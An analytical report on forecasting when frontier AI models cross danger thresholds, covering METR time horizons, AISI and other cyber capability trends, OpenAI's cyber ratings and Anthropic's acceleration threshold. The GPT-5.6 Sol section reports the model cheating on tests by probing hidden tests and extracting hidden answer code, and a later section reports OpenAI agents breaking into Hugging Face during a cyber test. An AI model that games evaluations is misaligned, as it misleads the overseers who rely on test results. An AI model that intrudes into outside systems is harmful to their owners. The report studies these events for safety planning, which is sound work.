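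Training on the published solutions could produce such a leap. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, such as the RE-Bench tasks. If so, the longer horizon is a valid measurement, but it partly reflects how many optimisation problems METR happened to include.

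### Noise in the human times

METR calculates its intervals as if each task's length were known exactly. Barry compared repeated timings of the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. The factor is four for lengths that researchers estimated without a successful timed attempt. Among the longest tasks, these errors skew toward overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to land in that group. A model that completes an overestimated task gets credit for too many hours.

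Capping every task at eight hours, a simple guard against such overestimates, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It measures what happens when the data become noisier and then extends that pattern backwards to data with no noise. He created 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise, refitted the horizons and summarised the results as

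horizon with added noise / measured horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of noise added, as a multiple of the noise already present, and k is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the measured one multiplied by e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the measured one. After correction, four curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before. The correction itself remains uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes lengthened it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%.

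Another bias may work in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues suspected that METR underestimated the lengths of the longest tasks because its estimates leave out failed human attempts, and Barry did not model those failures. It is therefore unclear whether the longest tasks are, on balance, shorter or longer than METR assumes.

The table shows how much later the crossing would come under each analysis if a forecaster started from Opus 4.6 and assumed a four-month doubling time.

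| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay in crossing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 h | none |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 1.7 months |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 2.1 months |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX correction | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |
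| Bottom of METR's interval | 5 h | 5.1 months |

Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions, and the figures support him. His alternatives stay within METR's interval, which already reflects the sampling of tasks, and moving from the bottom of that interval to the top changes the crossing date by 15 months. But the interval can't show how a model would perform on kinds of task missing from the suite.

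Most of Barry's changes shorten the 50% horizon, which would give a developer more time. Many of them also lengthen the 80% horizon, by up to a factor of two for some curves. A developer whose danger threshold requires 80% reliability may therefore have up to four months less time than METR's published figures suggest.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a minimum instead of an estimate

METR lists the horizon of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least 16 hours" means that the best estimate is above the range in which METR trusts its task suite. The interval extends below 16 hours because a different sample of tasks might have given a much shorter horizon.

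If the time horizon was 16 hours at METR's evaluation in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours in about 13 months. It would take 17 months if the starting horizon was 8.5 hours, and only six if it was 55 hours. The crossing date could therefore fall anywhere from September 2026 to August 2027, even if the growth rate were known exactly.

A minimum is also hard to include in a trend. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its fits, which avoids unreliable values but removes only high ones. If the strongest models are rising above the earlier trend, the fit will not show it. Entering Mythos as exactly 16 hours would understate its horizon if the true value is higher. Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and for those patients they use the probability of surviving at least that long.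 A forecaster could likewise include only the probability that Mythos's horizon exceeds 16 hours, which would reflect the model's strength without inventing an exact score.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: how to score cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on whether cheating counted as success. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software.

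Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours. Another treatment of the same attempts gave 71 hours, and counting cheating as success gave more than 270. At a doubling time of four months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 18. If the danger threshold is 160 hours, Sol is more than 15 months short of it under the usual rule but already past it if cheating counts as success.

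This sensitivity grew quickly. Counting cheating as success had moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forward by the equivalent of two months in November 2025, and GPT-5.4 by nearly five months in March 2026. Cheating on a long task especially affects a strong model's horizon because few other results constrain the far end of the curve.

Scoring cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have completed the task honestly, which is too harsh if it cheated only because cheating was easier. Scoring it as success assumes that Sol could have completed the task honestly. If METR detected every case, Sol's honest success rate on each task would lie between the two scores. Undetected cheating would still count as success, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high. METR also believes that the prompts in its agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change a model's measured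 horizon.

For a pause trigger, the right rule depends on the danger. Copying a hidden answer shows little about whether a model could carry out weeks of AI research, but if the developer is worried about break-ins, skill at finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is part of the relevant ability. The developer would have to choose the rule before seeing the results, since afterwards it could pick whichever figure suited it, 11 hours or 270.

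### Comparing models with human reliability

Each of these horizons is the task length at which a model succeeds at a fixed rate. But people also fail long tasks, so a model that succeeds 40% of the time may still do better than the professionals METR hired. An alternative measure accounts for this by using the longest task on which a model succeeds at least as often as a skilled person.

If both success rates follow logistic curves, the measure is the task length t at which the curves cross:

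log t = (β_AI × log h_AI − β_human × log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

Suppose people have a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.5, while the AI model has a β of 0.8, so its success rate falls faster than theirs as tasks get longer. The table shows how the two measures would grow.

| AI model's 50% horizon | Longest task on which it matches people |
|---|---|
| 2 h | 12 min |
| 4 h | 1.3 h |
| 8 h | 8 h |
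| 16 h | 51 h |

Each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the rival measure by more than six. The rival measure would pass 160 hours when the 50% horizon was about 25 hours. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, that is 11 months before it would reach 160 hours itself. If the model's curve became as shallow as the human curve while the model's 50% horizon was longer, the rival measure would have no upper limit.

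The rival measure suits a threshold defined by replacing skilled workers, because an employer would compare a model with the people available. It is less suitable for a harm that needs a fixed level of reliability. It also depends heavily on human failures, which are hard to interpret. Someone may abandon a ten-hour test because the pay is not worth the effort, which would make the model look better by comparison. The human curve is least certain for the longest tasks, where it would have to support a forecast, because there are so few timed attempts at them.

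### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Converting a gap in hours into months also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with two statistical models. Their baseline was Barry's best-performing version, in which every AI system's success falls with the logarithm of human time at the same rate. Their Model 1 keeps that structure but lets the relation between time and difficulty bend:

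log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the ability of the AI system, t is the human time, and f is a flexible curve that can only rise. All 26 systems share the same f. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one for each system, which left much less data per curve.

Model 2 adds the fact that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty:

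difficulty = f(log₂ t) + an effect of the task family + an effect of the single task

Model 2 also allows for repeated attempts at a task being correlated, since every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. It therefore gives less weight to extra runs of a task whose outcome is already predictable.

To check that the flexible curve captured a real pattern, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Keeping families together prevented a model from doing well just because it had already seen a nearly identical task. They used four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. One rule penalises the squared error of each predicted probability, while others test the 50% and 80% horizons. Both models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 combinations of rule and weighting.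 For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

Tasks that take 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2, so a model's horizon can lengthen within that range with little gain in ability. When the 50% horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes, the chance of success changes little at any task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Growth by the same multiple represents much more progress elsewhere on the scale.

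A similar irregularity between today's horizons and a danger threshold would move the crossing date. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours, the threshold is 160 hours, and ability rises at a steady rate. If each doubling normally takes four months, the wait is 16 months. If the two doublings from 20 to 80 hours each required only a quarter of the usual gain in ability, the wait would be 10 months. If they each required twice the usual gain, it would be 24 months. METR's existing tasks cannot show which case is closest because they stop at 30 hours.

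METR's chart might not reveal such an irregularity. Its horizons track Model 2's ability estimates (R² of 0.996 after rescaling) more closely than they track Model 2's own time horizons. The straight line could therefore continue even if 160-hour tasks turned out to be much easier or harder for AI than the chart implies.

Outside software, the conversion can fail altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's earlier work on video understanding and a study of labour-market tasks by Mertens and colleagues, both of which found little relation between human time and AI success. More precise timings would not make human time a useful measure of difficulty in such fields.

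### METR's November 2026 update

Later in the year, METR turned to longer and messier tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five difficult tasks, with ten working days of access. One was a language-model training competition with a limited budget, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, which it could no longer do by measuring a time horizon on short software tasks.

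Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR updated the time-horizon chart on 20 November. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

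Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but the task lengths are estimates. Random errors in those estimates would largely cancel out. If 30 tasks each had an error of the size Barry measured for untimed tasks, their average length would typically be wrong by only about 20%. But an error that all the estimators share would not cancel. If they all thought tasks took twice as long as they really do, every horizon in that range would be doubled, and a forecast based on a four-month doubling time would be four months too early. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks with the new results, along with an appendix on estimating difficulty, where such errors would matter most.

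The update also adds a capability index, the MCI. An index can help when models outgrow a test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a single benchmark cannot distinguish a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%, or two very weak models if both score zero. Combining easy and hard benchmarks extends the range, provided enough models take both for an analyst to place them on one scale. But an index has no natural unit, so a developer with a threshold of 160 hours would still need to find out which index value corresponds to 160-hour work. That conversion would be subject to the same uncertainty about the longest tasks.

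The results were much weaker on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason, Newsroom America reports, is that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a related gap inside the company. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

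These weaker results matter for a threshold such as automated AI research, which needs both good code and good decisions about what to try. If judgement is the harder part, the date of crossing the threshold depends on a trend that the software tasks do not measure. A score of zero is little help in fitting that trend. If METR's staff had rejected all of 20 independent designs, for example, the model's true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a laboratory that could cheaply generate hundreds of designs and recognise the good ones might already get useful work from the model. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

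## Cyber capability: a trend revised twice and a threshold that could not be ruled out

Skill at breaking into computer systems is easier to test than research judgement, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, measures this skill with METR's time-horizon method. Even so, AISI's estimate of the growth rate changed sharply within three months, and two new models then exceeded the revised trend.

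### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. According to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time.

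AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the earliest estimate of the trend. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, the length of cyber tasks that models completed with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes to over an hour. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months. It described eight months as an upper bound, so growth could have been faster, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

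In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success. The November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%, so the switch to 80% does not explain the change. The choice of models probably explains some of it. The February fit begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The earlier fit also includes the slower years before that.

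For a danger threshold four doublings away, the wait falls from 32 months to about 19. Counted from November 2025, the crossing date moves from July 2028 to June 2027. A developer that needed two years to prepare would have had eight months to spare under the first estimate, but under the second it would already have been five months late in starting.

AISI says it fitted the trend to only a small number of models. When it left out each model in turn, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Four doublings would then take 16 to 20 months, a much smaller spread than the 13-month revision. This makes it unlikely that one unusual model produced the faster trend, but the check can't detect errors shared by all the models or a later change in the trend. AISI also resampled its tasks and attempts 1,000 times, but the uncertainty bands it published from this cover only the horizons of individual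 models.

### Two models above both trends

By May, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI had trouble measuring by how much, just as METR could give only a minimum of 16 hours for Mythos's time horizon on software tasks. Mythos completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

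Six tasks are too few to establish 80% reliability. If a model completes all six, and the tasks are a random sample of long cyber tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate starts at 54%. Repeated attempts at the same six tasks add little evidence about how often it would succeed on others.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The answer greatly affects the crossing date. Suppose the new models are two doublings above the February trend line, and the danger threshold is four doublings above the line's present level.

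| What later models do | Months until the threshold |
|---|---|
| Fall back to the February line | 19 |
| Stay two doublings above it and grow at the old rate | 9 |
| Double every three months from the new level | 6 |

AISI's current tasks cannot settle which of these is happening. The institute is developing harder tests, some with active defences.

In later work on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If the four-month gap holds when the first model crosses a threshold, restrictions by the leading developer would give defenders only a few months before an open-weight model matches it.

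### Estimates from outside AISI

In mid-2025, Peters (2025), a researcher then moving into AI safety, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks. In what he called a rough research note, he reported a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. Lyptus Research, a non-profit, ran a larger study in 2026 with 291 new tasks and time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. Clark (2026) reports its results in *Import AI 452*. Peters says the grants that funded his work led to the founding of Lyptus, so the two studies are not independent.

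| Estimate | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time | Four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 2020 | about 5 months | 20 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 2023 | 8 months | 32 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | late 2024 | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months | 39 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 23 months |

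Lyptus's two figures, like AISI's, show faster growth among recent models. The two strongest models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, were above both of its trend lines. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at 80% success. Together, these results are decent evidence that the recent doubling time has been four to six months, although the studies share a method and many of the same models.

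The studies agree much less about the present level. At Peters's growth rate, a six-minute horizon in mid-2025 would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, about ten times as long. Differences in method probably account for most of the gap. In a follow-up, Peters (2025) listed the limits of his first study, including that each model got only one attempt.

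The measured capability also depends on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that one model's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At 5.7 months per doubling, that equals ten months of progress. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps its trend consistent but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. In its larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more.

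### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Those larger simulations are called cyber ranges. They imitate a small company network with no active defenders, and the model starts with access to part of it. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI reported that a checkpoint of Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

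The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval is roughly 11–60% for the older checkpoint and 31–83% for the newer one. If both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

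The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that it really is stronger, but if the older checkpoint had failed ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a split of three successes to none would still arise by chance about one time in five. Comparing the average number of completed steps would probably be more informative than comparing completions, because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

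Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. If danger begins when a model can finish such an attack at all, the older checkpoint has already crossed the threshold with its three completions. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, neither interval is narrow enough to show whether a checkpoint has crossed it. More attempts at one network would not show how often the model succeeds against networks in general, particularly defended ones.

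Turning these results into time horizons would greatly magnify the noise. If success fell with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, a 30% success rate at 20 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, while a 60% rate would imply 39 hours. These horizons differ by three doublings, or 14 months at AISI's February rate. AISI does not calculate horizons from its ranges because it has only two of them.

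AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. These two results can't prove that, but they show that it is risky to assume a test of one checkpoint applies to the next. A developer that tests only before release could miss a model crossing the danger threshold during training.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of ability at which a model needs stronger cyber safeguards, High and Critical. It defines them in words rather than by a time horizon. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected models to cross that level soon, so it began planning as though each new model could reach it.

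On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice.

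OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. Its decision depended on "canary thresholds", minimum scores on tests of three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI had looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required all three skills. A model that misses any of the scores is therefore below High, but one that reaches them all is not necessarily High, because the tests lack features of real targets such as active defences. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three scores, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

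The evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass a scenario more often than not. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test linked to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about one challenge in 34. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on any of three groups of challenges, though the two ran with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

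OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), a stronger claim than the one in the system card. In September, OpenAI was still calling it the first model it had "treated as" High, so it is unknown whether the February decision was a correct warning or a false alarm.

The Critical level covers much more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two, and a model with either one is Critical. The first is finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and developing working exploits for them, without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

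OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports that rating, since Sol still showed clear limitations against well-protected targets. But on 7 August, after several days of testing and expert advice, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

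This was one part of a broader slowdown. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

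On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better than Sol while using far fewer tokens. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

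This is far stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the definition requires success against "many" systems, and the published examples come from only a few. OpenAI gives no number for "many", so another evaluator could reach a different verdict from the same results.

### Waiting for proof or acting on a possibility

OpenAI's statements in August and September correspond to two different pause triggers. A proof rule fires when tests show that a model has crossed the danger threshold, while a precautionary rule fires when tests can no longer rule out that it has. For Astra, the precautionary rule fired 25 days before the proof rule.

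The gap between the two rules depends on how precise the tests are. Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% chance of completing a simulated attack, and the developer uses a 95% confidence interval. The proof rule requires the whole interval to be above 50%, while the precautionary rule requires only the upper end to be above 50%.

| Attempts | Successes that fire the precautionary rule | Successes that fire the proof rule |
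|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 41 | 60 |

With ten attempts, both checkpoints of Mythos Preview would trigger the precautionary rule but not the proof rule. With 100 attempts, the two rules would give different results only for models that succeed between 41 and 59 times.

The same logic applies to a threshold stated as a time horizon. If the upper end of the interval is a fixed multiple of the measured horizon, the precautionary rule fires early by:

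months early = doubling time × log₂(upper end / measured horizon)

If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the rule fires 4.7 months before the measured horizon reaches the threshold when the upper end of the interval is twice the measured horizon, and 9.4 months before when it is four times the measured horizon. Greater uncertainty therefore makes this rule fire earlier, whereas it delays the proof rule, because the measured horizon has to rise further above the threshold before the lower end of the interval exceeds it.

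The two rules give developers opposite incentives. Under a proof rule, a developer that runs few or poor tests can keep training longer, since weak tests rarely prove anything. Under a precautionary rule, it needs better tests to show that a pause is unnecessary, but it may also be tempted to publish an interval that is too narrow, for example by leaving out errors that affect every task.

The most serious objection to the precautionary rule is that it may fire for every model. Once models become too capable for a task suite to measure, the developer cannot rule out that they have crossed any threshold above the suite's range. If every new model then counts as possibly Critical, the label no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. OpenAI's canary thresholds partly solve this, because a model that fails to reach one of them is ruled out as Critical.

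That solution depends on choosing tests of abilities that an attacker needs. OpenAI's three tests could not rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, but Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks might have, since the model solved none of it. If OpenAI had made that test a fourth canary, it would have rated the model below High. This would have been the safer choice only if every severe attack required the skills Irregular tested. A canary that is too hard gives false reassurance, so a developer should use a model's failure on a test to rule out danger only if it has good reason to think an attacker needs the tested ability.

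"Cannot rule out" is also vague unless the developer states how small a chance it will accept. In the example where the upper end is twice the measured horizon, the developer accepts a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is higher than that. If it would accept only a 0.1% chance, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the trigger fires 7.4 months early instead of 4.7. OpenAI has not given a figure for its rule. Without a figure, a company under commercial pressure can decide that a possibility has become too remote to count.

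Acting early has drawbacks, including for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it monitored. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could affect tasks unrelated to security. If a model is below the threshold, defenders lose a useful tool for no gain in safety. That is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as tighter access and isolated computers, and to reserve a full pause for when there is stronger evidence.

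The precautionary rule gave OpenAI no warning before Astra existed. If Astra was Critical on 1 September, it had probably been Critical on 7 August too, so the rule prevented 25 days of work under weaker controls but most likely fired after Astra had crossed the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in came even earlier and did not involve Astra, which suggests that serious harm can begin below the Critical level. OpenAI had acted earlier for the High level, starting to plan before any model had reached the canary thresholds.

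## Anthropic's pace-of-progress threshold: detecting that a trend has become steeper

OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for how fast its models improve, because faster progress means they will reach every other danger threshold sooner. If a threshold is 12 months away and the pace of progress doubles, models will cross it in six months. A developer that needs nine months of lead time would then be three months late instead of having three months to spare.

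### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The version in effect since July 2026 includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

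According to this summary, an expectation of doubled progress is enough to meet the first condition and a plausible link to AI is enough to meet the second, without proof of either. But the baseline is demanding, because Anthropic has to compare the present pace with the fastest sustained earlier period, not an average one.

A company can cross a threshold of this kind before any of its models is catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Crossing the threshold means that forecasts based on the old pace are no longer safe to plan with.

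### The index and its slope

Anthropic measures its pace of progress with the AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, describes how the AECI combines about 300 models and several hundred benchmarks, most of them internal, into one score per model. Like Moss's reanalysis of METR's tasks, the index uses item response theory, so it can score a model that has not been run on every benchmark. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

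To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and one after it:

acceleration = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

An index point has no natural meaning, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. One reader of METR's graph estimates that the AECI has recently risen by 29 points a year. If growth has sped up 1.9 times, the earlier rate was about 15. If Naam's rule held for Anthropic's version of the index, the 80% horizon would have gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two. A threshold four doublings away would then be eight months off instead of 16.

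The ratio also depends on the index's scale. If a point near the top of the scale represents less progress than one lower down, the line can steepen even when progress hasn't sped up.

### From 1.5 to 1.9

Anthropic's published estimates of acceleration rose through the autumn. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave 1.7. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its own estimate on 5 November, after both cards had appeared.

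METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

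| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4 |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The two figures below METR's main estimate come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of analysis adds more uncertainty here than the interval covers.

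METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with clear goals. It rests on much more than the index. METR saw figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic could redact anything not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

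Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that even insiders found hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already noted that Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

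### Why a change of slope takes so long to see

A forecaster can measure a level with one good test, but measuring a growth rate takes several models spread over time. If models appear at even intervals, the variance of the fitted slope is approximately:

variance of slope ≈ 12 × d × σ² / T³

Here d is the time between models, σ is the typical distance of a model from the trend line, and T is the length of the observation window. The variance is inversely proportional to T³ because a longer window contains more models, which contributes one factor of T, and spreads them over more time, which contributes two more. Halving the window multiplies the variance by eight and the typical error by about 2.8.

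In an invented example, a developer's index rises by 15 points a year for 18 months and then by 30 points a year. A new model appears every two months, and each typically lies two points above or below the trend line. The table uses the exact formula, because the approximation is poor when there are only a few models, and assumes that the forecaster already knows the size of this scatter.

| Time since the change | Models | 95% range for the new slope | 95% range for the acceleration |
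|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 19 to 41 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 12 months | 7 | 26 to 34 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 24 months | 13 | 28 to 32 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

After six months, the developer can be fairly sure that progress has sped up but can't tell whether it has doubled. After a year, the range for the speedup is nearly as wide as METR's. A second year helps little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the old slope, which new models don't help to estimate. Even if the developer knew the new slope exactly, the range would still run from about 1.7 to 2.3.

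A rule that fires only when a doubling is proven would fire very late. If progress had become 2.5 times as fast, the lower end of the range would typically take about 14 months to rise above 2. By then the index would have gained 44 points, almost three years of progress at the old pace. A rule that fires whenever a doubling is possible can easily give a false alarm. With only three models after the breakpoint, the range would usually include 2 even if progress had not sped up. A developer using that rule needs a minimum number of models before relying on the result.

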